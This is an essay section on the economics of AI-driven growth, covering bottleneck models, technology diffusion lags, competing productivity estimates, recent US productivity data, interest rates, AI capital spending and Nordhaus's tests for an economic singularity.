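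Aiming research at the bottlenecks could also speed up automation. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that firms would direct innovation at the tasks that hold them back, because those are the most valuable to automate. Firms surely would, but they had the same incentive throughout the twentieth century, and the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year already includes their efforts. Directed research would change the forecast only if AI made hard tasks easier to automate, not just more profitable to automate.

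Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third kind of input. This might change less than it seems, since machines in Jones and Tonetti's model are already perfect substitutes for people in any task the machines can do. The suggestion that people and AI often do a task jointly is a bigger problem for the model. Better machines would then raise human productivity within the slowest tasks, which can't happen in the model because each task uses either people or machines.

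The tasks themselves might change too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of steps that firms bundle into tasks and jobs. AI can run several neighboring steps as one chain, without a person in between. Suppose a report takes ten steps and AI can do all but the fifth. Someone has to take over in the middle, check what came before and hand the work back. Once AI can do the fifth step, those handovers disappear, so the last improvement raises productivity much more than the earlier ones did. In such a model, productivity rises slowly for long stretches and then jumps. An estimate of σ made during a slow stretch would imply that human work was a severe bottleneck, but it would hold only until firms reorganized.

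If machines eventually replace people in every task that growth needs, something other than human labor will limit growth. Bayesian Investor expects it to be energy. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income today, so the last row of the table above gives the ceiling on output if every other input became infinite. That ceiling is 20 times today's output if σ between resources and everything else is 0.5, but only 3.6 times if σ is 0.3. Better technology could raise the ceiling by getting more from each ton of ore or acre of land, but adding more machines could not.

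## How quickly do new technologies show up in productivity?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms give a task to machines as soon as machines become cheaper than people. Real firms have often taken decades to do so. Electricity did little for productivity in the United States or Europe until about thirty years after its invention (Aghion and Bunel, 2024, *AI and Growth*). Engineers had the transistor and the basic design of computer systems by the end of the 1940s, but the surge in productivity came some fifty years later (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*).

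The length of the delay can decide whether a technology causes a takeoff. If AI eventually raises the economy's output by 50 percent, it adds about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth when the gain is spread over thirty years, and more than 8 points when it is spread over five. A constant delay need not lower growth, though. If technology improves steadily and firms are always ten years behind it, output grows at the same rate, only ten years later. Delays do more harm in a feedback loop, where the extra output from AI has to fund the next round of AI, because each round has to wait for the output from the one before.

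### Why factories kept their steam-age layout

A steam-powered factory had one engine, which turned a long shaft running through the building. Belts carried power from the shaft to the machines, so the machines had to stand side by side along it. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shaft. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor and owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, which led to the assembly line. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the whole change to between 1880 and 1930. Electric motors saved energy, but Devine considers the increase in output from the same capital and labor more important.

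Factory owners had a good reason to delay switching from steam to electricity. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes the economic historian Paul David, who blamed the delay on the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Suppose a new electric factory can make a shirt for $10, including $4 for the building and machines, while an old steam factory that is already paid for can make it for $8. Anyone starting from nothing would build the electric factory, but the owner of the old one would save $2 a shirt by keeping it until it wears out. In the 1920s, when the new layout spread, productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of US manufacturing industries.

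### How long technologies take to arrive

Diego Comin and several co-authors have measured how long technologies take to reach different countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The table shows some of these results.

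| Technology | Year of invention | Average years until a country adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Digital technologies have clearly spread faster, but 4G had an advantage because phone companies and their customers already had most of what they needed. AI has a similar advantage, since people can use it on the computers and phones they own. Solar power and electric cars look slow partly because Fink and colleagues count from the first silicon cell and an early prototype. The starting date for AI is just as debatable. Aghion and Bunel count from the 1990s, when methods that learn from data became dominant, so a thirty-year delay would be ending about now. If we count from ChatGPT's release in 2022,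 the delay would end in the 2050s.

These averages also include many poor countries, and they measure when a technology arrives, not when it raises productivity. Comin and Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), distinguish when a technology arrives from how intensively people use it. Getting electricity twenty years late shifts a country's curve of electricity use over time to the right, while getting it on time but using half as much shifts the curve down. Fink and colleagues find that once a technology has arrived, developing economies use it only about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones.

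### The productivity J-curve

Reorganizing a firm takes work that statisticians mostly don't count as output. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For three years, ten of them redesign procedures and retrain their colleagues, so measured output falls to 90 units a year. When they return to their usual work, the new procedures let the firm produce 110. Measured productivity jumps by 22 percent, but the firm is only 10 percent more productive than at the start, and part of that gain is a return on the thirty worker-years it invested in reorganizing.

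Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call this dip followed by a rise *The Productivity J-Curve*. Official figures understate productivity growth while firms make these unmeasured investments and overstate it once the investments pay off. After adjusting for investments that go with computer hardware and software, they find that the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official figure.

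The J-curve correction is meaningful but too small to hide a takeoff. In the 2018 version of *The Productivity J-Curve*, adjusted TFP was 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004, and the gap widened by only about 0.3 percentage points a year over the next thirteen years. Official figures still understated growth decades after firms began buying computers, so the investment phase can last a very long time. The 2018 version describes the effect of AI as small but growing, and that effect could be much larger now.

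### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent in ten years. He gets this figure by multiplying a few numbers, using Hulten's theorem that if a task becomes slightly cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by the percentage saving times the task's share of GDP.

With the inputs that Aghion and Bunel report, AI could help with tasks worth $19.90 of every $100 of GDP. Using AI would be profitable for 23 percent of those, worth $4.58. Labor makes up 57 percent of that amount, or $2.61, and AI saves 27 percent of the labor cost, or 70 cents. TFP therefore rises by about 0.7 percent over the decade, close to Acemoglu's published figure.

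Aghion and Bunel use the same formula and get a gain almost ten times as large.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 19.9% | 60% | They use a study based on workers' abilities instead of individual tasks |
| Share of those where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | They expect computing to get 22% cheaper every year |
| Labor cost saved | 27% | 40% | They add a study of programmers and use later results from a call center |
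| Labor share in those tasks | 57% | 57% | No change |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | |

The larger share of affected tasks triples the result, the larger profitable share roughly doubles it, and the larger saving raises it by about half. The change to the profitable share is the easiest to defend, because Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time, and using it for a decade assumes that AI never gets cheaper. Changing only the profitable share would raise Acemoglu's total to about 1.5 percent.

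The other changes are more debatable. The 60 percent is a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the share of GDP is similar. In the added study, programmers finished a single small project 56 percent faster, and Acemoglu had left it out because the task was so narrow. Across the ranges they consider plausible, Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of extra growth a year.

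Other economists' estimates vary even more. Haskel and Corrado cite published forecasts that AI will add between 0.12 and 3.5 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth, most of them based on this kind of task accounting. They prefer to extrapolate from recent investment in software and other intangible assets. Their central estimates are up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, according to a Canadian research institute's announcement of a talk by Haskel (MS2Discovery, *Distinguished Visiting Speaker AI as an Innovation*).

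Aghion and Bunel also compare AI with earlier technologies. Electricity coincided with a rise in Europe's labor productivity growth from 1.8 to 3.1 percent a year, and information technology coincided with a rise in US growth from 1.4 to 2.2 percent. Similar gains from AI would raise annual productivity growth by 1.3 or 0.8 percentage points. In both cases growth later fell below its starting rate, to 1.4 percent in Europe in the 1930s and 1.0 percent in the United States after 2007.

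### What the formula leaves out

Even if AI could do every task profitably and reduced labor costs to zero, Acemoglu's formula with a labor share of 57 percent would give a productivity gain of only 57 percent, or 5.7 percentage points a year for a decade, after which growth would return to normal. Because no inputs to the formula can produce explosive growth, a low result isn't evidence against explosive growth. The formula also relies on Hulten's theorem, which is accurate only for small changes. The effects of large changes depend on how well tasks substitute for one another.

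The formula, like Jones and Tonetti's lists of tasks from 1950, starts from a fixed set of tasks, so it misses any that AI might create. It also misses faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls this the biggest problem, because Acemoglu claims to assess AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out its most important channel. The essay suggests that just making research more reliant on computing could double productivity growth. That doubling might fade if returns to research diminish strongly. Aghion and Bunel also leave out research and call their estimate a lower bound in that respect. They also warn that new ideas still need testing. An AI system can propose millions of new materials, but someone has to make them and find out whether they work.

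Finally, the estimated savings come from experiments with AI from 2023 or earlier. AI has improved a lot since then, but larger savings on the same tasks would not change the result much. If AI let people do 2.5 times as much in each affected task, as one METR researcher estimates for Anthropic's research staff, it would save 60 percent of labor costs on those tasks. Acemoglu's total would rise only to about 1.6 percent, because it counts so few tasks. Better AI would raise the total more by increasing the number of tasks it can do profitably.

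### What the figures show so far

US productivity growth has recovered from a weak decade, but only to its long-run average. The latest Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, from the release that also reported the record-low labor share, measure output per hour in nonfarm businesses.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
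| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity grew at an annualized 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but estimates for single quarters are unreliable. The Bureau raised its second-quarter estimate from 1.4 percent to 2.1 percent, and it will publish a revised third-quarter figure on December 8.

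Baily and colleagues, like Jones, think the economy may need AI just to keep growth where it is, because the gains from earlier computing may be fading. So a return to average growth doesn't prove that AI has had no effect.

Adoption figures depend heavily on whom a survey asks and what counts as using AI. Baily and colleagues compare several.

| Survey | What it counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
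| US Census Bureau | Firms that use AI | March 2026 | 17% |
| McKinsey | Firms that use AI, many of them large | November 2025 | 88% |
| Gallup | Workers who have used AI at work | Late 2025 | 50% |
| Gallup | Workers who use AI daily | Late 2025 | 13% |
| Pew Research Center | Workers who do at least some of their work with AI | September 2025 | 21% |

The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of firms, most of them small, which probably explains most of the gap with McKinsey. The two Gallup figures show that many workplaces have adopted AI, but most workers do not use it much. Use is also concentrated in a few industries. In May 2026, 31 percent of job postings in the information sector mentioned AI skills, compared with an average of 7 percent across all sectors.

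### From faster tasks to higher output

In controlled studies, workers who use AI usually get more done. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas 2026) summarizes dozens of these studies. Customer service agents resolved 14 to 15 percent more problems per hour, and in trials with nearly 5,000 software developers, those who used AI completed 26 percent more units of code. But small business owners in Kenya earned no more on average with an AI adviser, and in a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

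The effects are much harder to find across whole firms. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, about 70 percent of firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Humlum and Vestergaard followed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations where AI is useful. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent. This doesn't rule out higher output, since workers can produce more without working longer or earning more. But in a survey of European firms, AI raised labor productivity by 4 percent on average.

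Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap. In a 2024 survey, 23 percent of working-age Americans had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and users saved 5 to 6 percent of their hours. Averaged over users and non-users, that is about 1.4 percent of hours. Output may have risen by less if some workers took the saved time as leisure or had to wait for colleagues. Imas gives the example of a programmer who writes code twice as fast but still has to attend meetings and wait for code review.

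A St. Louis Federal Reserve estimate, also based on workers' own reports of time saved, puts the total productivity gain from AI since ChatGPT's release at up to 1.1 to 1.3 percent, or less than half a percentage point a year over almost three years. Productivity grew by an average of 2.5 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, one point faster than in 2007–2019, so AI would account for less than half of the improvement even on this generous estimate. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate of AI's contribution in 2025 is only 0.01 points.

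### Has the payoff begun?

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that AI has begun to show up in US productivity. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma 2026) reports that the government had just reduced its count of new US jobs in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output kept growing at a healthy pace. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity rose by about 2.7 percent that year and said that the economy was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase". Jason Furman, an economist who had doubted that AI was visible in the aggregate data, came to agree in March.

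Brynjolfsson himself cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of strong growth, and later data have not strengthened the evidence for one. The Bureau now puts growth in 2025 at 2.3 percent instead of 2.7. Furman had cited growth of 2.8 percent over one year, and the latest one-year figure is 2.1 percent. Productivity growth thus seems to have slowed during 2026, even as AI became far more capable.

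Hiring cycles could explain much of the earlier strength in productivity growth. Suppose firms hired 2 percent more people than they needed after the pandemic, then let their workforces shrink back over two years while output grew as usual. Productivity growth would be about a percentage point higher in each of those years, without any change in technology, and would then return to normal.

Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, accepts that overhiring explains the earlier job cuts in information technology. He still sees a large contribution from AI, because the industry kept cutting jobs while its output boomed. But Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms.

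Capital spending could also explain some of the gain. Output per hour rises when workers have more equipment, even if nobody uses it more efficiently. If capital has a weight of one-third, raising the growth of capital per hour by 1.5 percentage points adds half a point to productivity growth. Shifting spending from housing to data centers, which need fewer workers per dollar, can also raise average output per hour without making any worker more productive. TFP figures remove the effect of extra capital, so they are a better test of whether AI has made production more efficient.

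If AI is the reason firms are hiring less, however, then slow hiring is part of AI's effect and not a rival explanation. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examines payroll records up to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent after November 2022, while employment in less exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent. The exposed group is therefore 19 percent smaller than if it had grown at the same rate as the less exposed group. Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring, and it remains after excluding technology firms and adjusting for interest rates.

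The gap among young workers is some evidence that AI has begun to change whom firms hire, but we can infer little from it about total productivity. The study finds no such gap among experienced workers and no economy-wide displacement. The gap among young workers also shrinks after accounting for education, and part of it began before many people used generative AI.

### Could AI shorten its own delay?

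Individual workers learn to use AI quickly. At the call center, agents with an AI assistant were 14 percent more productive in the first month, and the gain leveled off at about 25 percent after three months. The long delays with electricity and computers came from redesigning factories and firms, and AI could speed up some of that work. It can write the code that connects it to a firm's older systems and can train staff. Software also becomes obsolete much faster than a factory does, so fewer owners have a reason to wait as the steam-factory owner did. Brynjolfsson describes a small group of users whose AI agents handle whole projects, finishing in hours what used to take weeks.

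But nontechnical obstacles cause much of the delay at firms. Baily and colleagues list regulation, skill shortages and high costs among the barriers, and they expect companies built on digital technology from the start to move first. Other firms may need to break up old departments and reassign staff, which managers may resist however good the software is. A firm that wants AI to do physical work must also buy robots and perhaps redesign its buildings, so it would face the same economics as the owner of a steam-powered factory considering electrification.

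Firms still seem to need the usual complementary investments. In the European survey, each additional percentage point of spending on training was associated with a productivity gain 5.9 points larger. In Denmark, 8 percent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of AI, compared with 17 percent at firms that actively encouraged its use. If AI made these efforts unnecessary, we'd expect firms that spend little on training to catch up with those that spend more.

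The most direct evidence would come from following firms from the date they adopt AI. If AI is shortening the delay between its adoption and the resulting productivity gains, firms that started in 2026 should reach their full gains sooner than firms that started in 2023. The speed of the gains matters more than their size, since later adopters also get better AI, which could make their gains larger. Ordinary small firms should also close the gap with technology companies, and the share of workers who use AI daily should rise toward the share who have tried it. A rise in the number of firms that report using AI wouldn't show any of this.

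## What do interest rates and AI investment imply about expected growth?

Interest rates and AI investment partly reflect what lenders and companies expect from AI, while productivity statistics measure only its effects so far. Anyone who buys a thirty-year government bond is taking a view on the economy of the 2050s, and a company that spends $200 billion a year, much of it on data centers, must expect a lot of paying customers. In 2026, lenders and companies seem to expect different things, since long-term interest rates are unremarkable while spending on AI is enormous.

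### Why would fast growth raise interest rates?

Suppose a family expects to be twice as rich in ten years. An extra dollar will matter less to them then, perhaps half as much, so they would lend a dollar today only if they got at least two back after inflation, which is an interest rate of about 7 percent a year. If most families expected the same, few would want to save and many would want to borrow, so interest rates would rise until saving matched borrowing.

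Economists write this as

r = ρ + θg

where r is the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation), ρ is how impatient people are, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and θ is how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. For the family above, θ is 1. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, give an example with θ at 1 and ρ at 1 percent. Growth of 1 percent a year then means a real interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent means 31 percent.

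Automation would also make capital more profitable. If capital is worth three years' output, 5 percent of it wears out each year, and its owners receive a third of income, then its net return is about 6 percent a year. If machines did all the work and their owners received all the income, the net return would be about 28 percent, and firms borrowing to buy more machines would bid up interest rates.

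Uncertainty pushes the other way, because people save more when the future might turn out badly. With v as the variance of growth, the formula becomes

r = ρ + θg − ½θ²v

If θ is 2 and growth typically differs from its average by 10 percentage points, the last term lowers the interest rate by 2 points, which cancels the effect of one extra point of expected growth.

Fear of a catastrophe can raise or lower interest rates, depending on whether people expect to survive it. People save for a depression, so fear of one lowers rates. Nobody saves for the years after human extinction, so a 1 percent annual risk of extinction raises rates by about one percentage point. There is some evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. High long-term rates could therefore mean that investors expect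 either explosive growth or extinction, but low rates are evidence that they don't confidently expect either.

Faster expected growth does not always raise interest rates. If people care only about how rich they are compared with their neighbors, growth that enriches everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. Trammell has also shown that if growth keeps bringing new goods worth buying, an extra dollar can stay valuable however rich people become.

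### How closely do rates follow growth?

Most earlier studies estimated real interest rates from ordinary bond yields, using past inflation to estimate expected inflation. Chow and colleagues instead use inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, from the United States, Britain and a dozen other countries. For a sample of 89 countries, they subtract professional forecasters' ten-year inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields. They also adjust for the risk that a government won't repay.

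When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecasts by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, depending on the data and the time span. The average was about 0.5 points, so expected growth of 30 percent would still raise real rates by about 14 points.

That calculation extrapolates far beyond the data. The main estimates leave out every case in which expected growth changed by more than half a point between surveys, so the same relationship may not hold for a change of 28 points. Changes in expected growth also explain at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. The 2023 paper's planned test of cause and effect, using news about patents, was unfinished.

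In an earlier blog post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed to a fifty-year inflation-linked bond that Britain sold in 2021 at a real rate of −2.4 percent. A buyer who held it to the end would get back about 30 cents of purchasing power for each dollar invested. Investors who expected to be extremely rich or dead would have little reason to accept that loss. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it.

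Rates have risen since then. The real yield on thirty-year US government bonds was 2.7 percent in May 2026. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded that March, Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were still not reflected in interest rates.

They might not show up even if investors took them fairly seriously. The table uses θ = 1 and ρ = 1 percent, as in the first formula, and assumes that growth is 1 percent a year without a takeoff. In a takeoff, growth jumps to 30 percent after twenty years and stays there for the last ten years of a thirty-year bond.

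| Chance of a takeoff | Real yield on a thirty-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

The yield rises slowly because a bond is nearly worthless to someone who has become twenty times richer, so its price depends almost entirely on its value if no takeoff happens. Even a 50 percent chance of a takeoff only about halves the price. Spread over thirty years, that loss adds 2.1 percentage points to the yield.

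In the table, today's 2.7 percent yield implies a one-in-five chance of a takeoff only if the yield would otherwise be 2 percent, and economists can't estimate that baseline nearly precisely enough. Brookings' *What next for r* reports an estimate of 0 to 1.2 percent for the natural rate in advanced economies, which is the real rate on safe assets once temporary disturbances have passed. The same estimate was above 7 percent in the early 1980s and has fallen mainly because of aging populations and slow productivity growth. Forces unrelated to AI have clearly moved interest rates by more than a modest chance of a takeoff would.

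Estimates of the US natural rate of interest have risen by about a percentage point since 2020. Government deficits are the obvious rival explanation, since governments that borrow more compete with other borrowers for savings. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, examined how markets reacted to news about deficits and AI, and found that neither kind of news explains the increase. Similar estimates reported by Haver Analytics are higher than in 2019 in all eleven advanced economies covered, including Japan, so a purely American cause seems unlikely.

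Bond yields are more informative about extreme forecasts. For example, the GATE model forecasts growth of 23 percent in 2027. If most bond investors believed that forecast and expected a share of the gains, a real yield of 2.7 percent would be very hard to explain.

### What happens to bonds when a new model comes out?

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found that long-term US yields fell around AI model releases. If investors thought better AI meant faster growth, yields should have risen when a company released an impressive model. The study covered 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for weeks. The declines were concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected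 general AI sooner.

By the simple formula, with θ at 2, each release would have lowered expected growth by about 0.05 points a year. Thirty releases would have lowered it by 1.5 points, which is most of normal US growth. Andrews and Farboodi find this surprisingly large and consider several other explanations:

- The gains from AI may go to shareholders, while the people who buy bonds expect lower wages and so save more.
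- Rich people save more of their income than others, so AI profits may add to the supply of savings.
- Faster growth would make US government debt easier to repay. However, the cost of insuring that debt against default barely moved around the releases.

The first explanation comes from the economist Caleb Maresca, who had earlier built a model with the opposite result. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, people who are richer when AI arrives control more of it. Competition to build wealth before then raises interest rates to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition. Who receives the gains from AI can therefore determine whether it raises or lowers interest rates.

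*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) makes the falling yields still harder to interpret. It adds open models, which anyone can download, bringing the total to 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases but rose by about 0.1 points around open ones, and the average over all releases was close to zero. The two groups use similar technology, so expected growth alone can't easily explain the difference. Björkegren also found that it made little difference whether Metaculus forecasters moved their dates earlier or later.

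*Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, an analysis by the large bond investor PIMCO, attributes about half of the decline in long-term yields around AI releases to a lower term premium, the extra return that investors demand for tying up money for a long time. That part of the decline may not reflect expectations about future interest rates. The event studies are decent evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but very weak evidence of how much growth those investors expect.

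### What five companies' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use the total capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to infer what the companies' managers believe.

| Year | Capital spending, $ billions | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% |
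| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4% |

Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s. The 2026 forecast may already be too low, because Fortune reported plans in October totaling as much as $740 billion for the four largest companies, compared with $690 billion for the same four in the table. Goldman Sachs expects $7.6 trillion of AI investment over five years, according to a Reuters column.

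The calculation runs as follows:

1. The AI sector produces output from capital, and its productivity can suddenly jump in a boom. Firms keep adding capital until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover wear and the return that investors require. If a boom multiplies productivity by some factor B, the amount of capital worth owning is also multiplied by B.
2. AI hardware loses a quarter of its value each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 just replaced what wore out, the companies owned 155/0.25, or $620 billion, of capital.
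3. After the boom they replace the year's wear, expand to B times $620 billion, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Total spending is 620 × (1.75B − 0.75).
4. Spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, which makes B about 2.7.

If managers are investing sensibly, they must believe that AI-sector productivity has risen about 2.7-fold. The sector was only about 3 percent of the economy before the boom, so a gain of that size would raise GDP by about 5 percent.

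Wachter and Wachter then suppose that 2029 and 2030 each have a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size. The last column spreads the gain over the seven years from 2024 to 2030.

| Further booms | Probability | AI's share of output afterward | GDP added by 2030 | Added growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% | 0.8 points |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% | 2.6 points |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% | 6.8 points |

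Only the first row comes from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter assumed the two 50 percent chances because 50 percent represents the greatest possible uncertainty, so the range of 5 to 58 points mostly reflects that assumption.

Their long-run growth estimate, about 7 percent a year, comes from the stock market instead. In May 2026, annual dividends on the S&P 500 were about 1 percent of share prices. If investors require a real return of about 8 percent a year, the other 7 percentage points must come from dividend growth. A 4 percent chance each year of another 2.7-fold boom would give the AI sector that much growth on average.

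The whole economy would grow at 7 percent only once AI made up nearly all of it. With no further booms by 2030, AI adds 30 percent to GDP by 2050 on average, or about 1 percent a year. The 7 percent also depends on a guess that investors demand a return 5 percentage points higher on shares than on safe bonds. If they demand only 3 points more, expected growth falls to 5 percent. It falls by about as much if companies also return 2 percent of their value each year by buying back shares, which the dividend figures leave out.

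### Would the companies spend this much without a boom?

Investors in AI might be wrong. Telephone companies laid far more fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s than customers turned out to need, and Wachter and Wachter say that if the AI boom fails to materialize, the investment in it will be the largest misallocation of capital in history.

Rivalry could also lead companies to overspend, even if each one acts sensibly. Suppose five companies compete for a market that will eventually be worth $1 trillion, and each thinks it has a 40 percent chance of winning all of it. Together they would be willing to invest as if the market were worth $2 trillion. Wachter and Wachter check for this by repeating the calculation for each company, and find an implied boom of 2.0-fold for Amazon and up to 6.1-fold for Oracle. These results don't rule out rivalry, because a company that expects to take its competitors'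 customers would also invest heavily, even if the sector as a whole gained nothing.

Most of the spending comes late in the period, so what it buys has less time to wear out. Allowing for that raises the implied boom to between 3.4-fold and 5-fold. But some of the spending may be preparation for booms that haven't happened yet, which would lower the implied boom. Also, 44 percent of the total spending is an estimate for 2027, a year for which none of the five companies had published a spending forecast.

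A bigger problem is that the model holds the output of every other industry fixed, so each dollar AI companies produce adds a dollar to GDP. If half of that output replaced work that other firms would have done, and the freed workers found no other work, the gain would be only half as large. AI may also benefit customers in ways that don't appear in AI companies' output, which would make the gain larger.

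Weak links would reduce it much more. If the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else were 0.5, even unlimited AI would raise GDP by only about 3 percent, for the same reason as with free software. But AI companies' revenue would then shrink as they produced more, and companies that are multiplying their spending must expect revenue to grow. They are betting that AI will keep becoming useful for new tasks, or that it substitutes for other inputs better than past computing did.

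### Can bondholders and technology companies both be right?

Low bond yields and huge investment are compatible if growth will probably be ordinary but has a small chance of being spectacular. Wachter and Wachter model an economy in which AI has become the dominant sector and booms arrive with a 4 percent chance each year. The booms raise expected annual growth by about 3.7 percentage points, the extra return that investors demand on shares by about 3 points, and the safe interest rate by only about half a point. As in the table of bond yields, a safe bond is worth most in years without a boom, so its price hardly reflects the booms.

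Bond yields could also understate expected growth because faster growth would reduce the risk of government default. If AI raised US growth by 2 percentage points a year for thirty years, government debt would fall from about 120 percent of GDP to 65 percent, other things equal. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the lower default risk could reduce yields by 0.2 to 0.4 points, which would cancel 40 to 80 percent of the half-point rise.

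Bond yields can therefore be evidence against a model only if it predicts a takeoff that is soon and almost certain, and if bondholders would share in the gains. They can't distinguish a model in which growth stays at 2 percent forever from one in which it has a 10 percent chance of exploding in the 2040s. Capital spending is evidence against forecasts as low as Acemoglu's, at least as a guide to what managers believe, because even the scenario with no further booms adds far more to output than those forecasts do. But that scenario adds less than one percentage point to annual growth, which is consistent with both the slow start in Jones and Tonetti's simulations and the early years of an explosion.

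Investors also have no special knowledge of β or of how well tasks substitute for one another. Many read the same forecasts as everyone else, so market prices may match a growth model's predictions only because investors have heard of the model.

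## Which observations would tell the models apart?

Bond prices and investment plans reflect people's expectations about AI, which may rest on the same doubtful models everyone else uses. A better test would look for early signs of a takeoff in production itself. In the best-known attempt, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus works out how an economy heading for explosive growth should look and checks US data for six signs of it.

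In Nordhaus's model, the economy runs on labor and on information capital, such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is above 1, firms keep shifting their spending toward information capital as it improves. Growth speeds up because this capital can be accumulated. In one simulation, labor is fixed, machines improve by 10 percent a year and σ is 1.25. Growth exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. Wages are rising by 200 percent a year in year 80 because output is enormous, even though labor's share of it is tiny.

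The table gives the results from Nordhaus's 2017 draft, which used the same six tests.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | US evidence up to about 2014 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labor is above 1 | Close to 1, and too imprecise to say which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
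| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Rising, mainly because of intellectual property such as software | Positive |
| Official figures miss more and more productivity growth | No sign of it in industries outside information technology | Negative |

Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive trends. Capital's share of income would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take twenty years. In the simulation, that is roughly when growth passes 20 percent a year. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. Davidson counts seven tests in the published paper instead of six, with five against a singularity and two for a very slow approach to one. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, but wrote in the published introduction that the tests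 "can give early warning signs of its occurrence".

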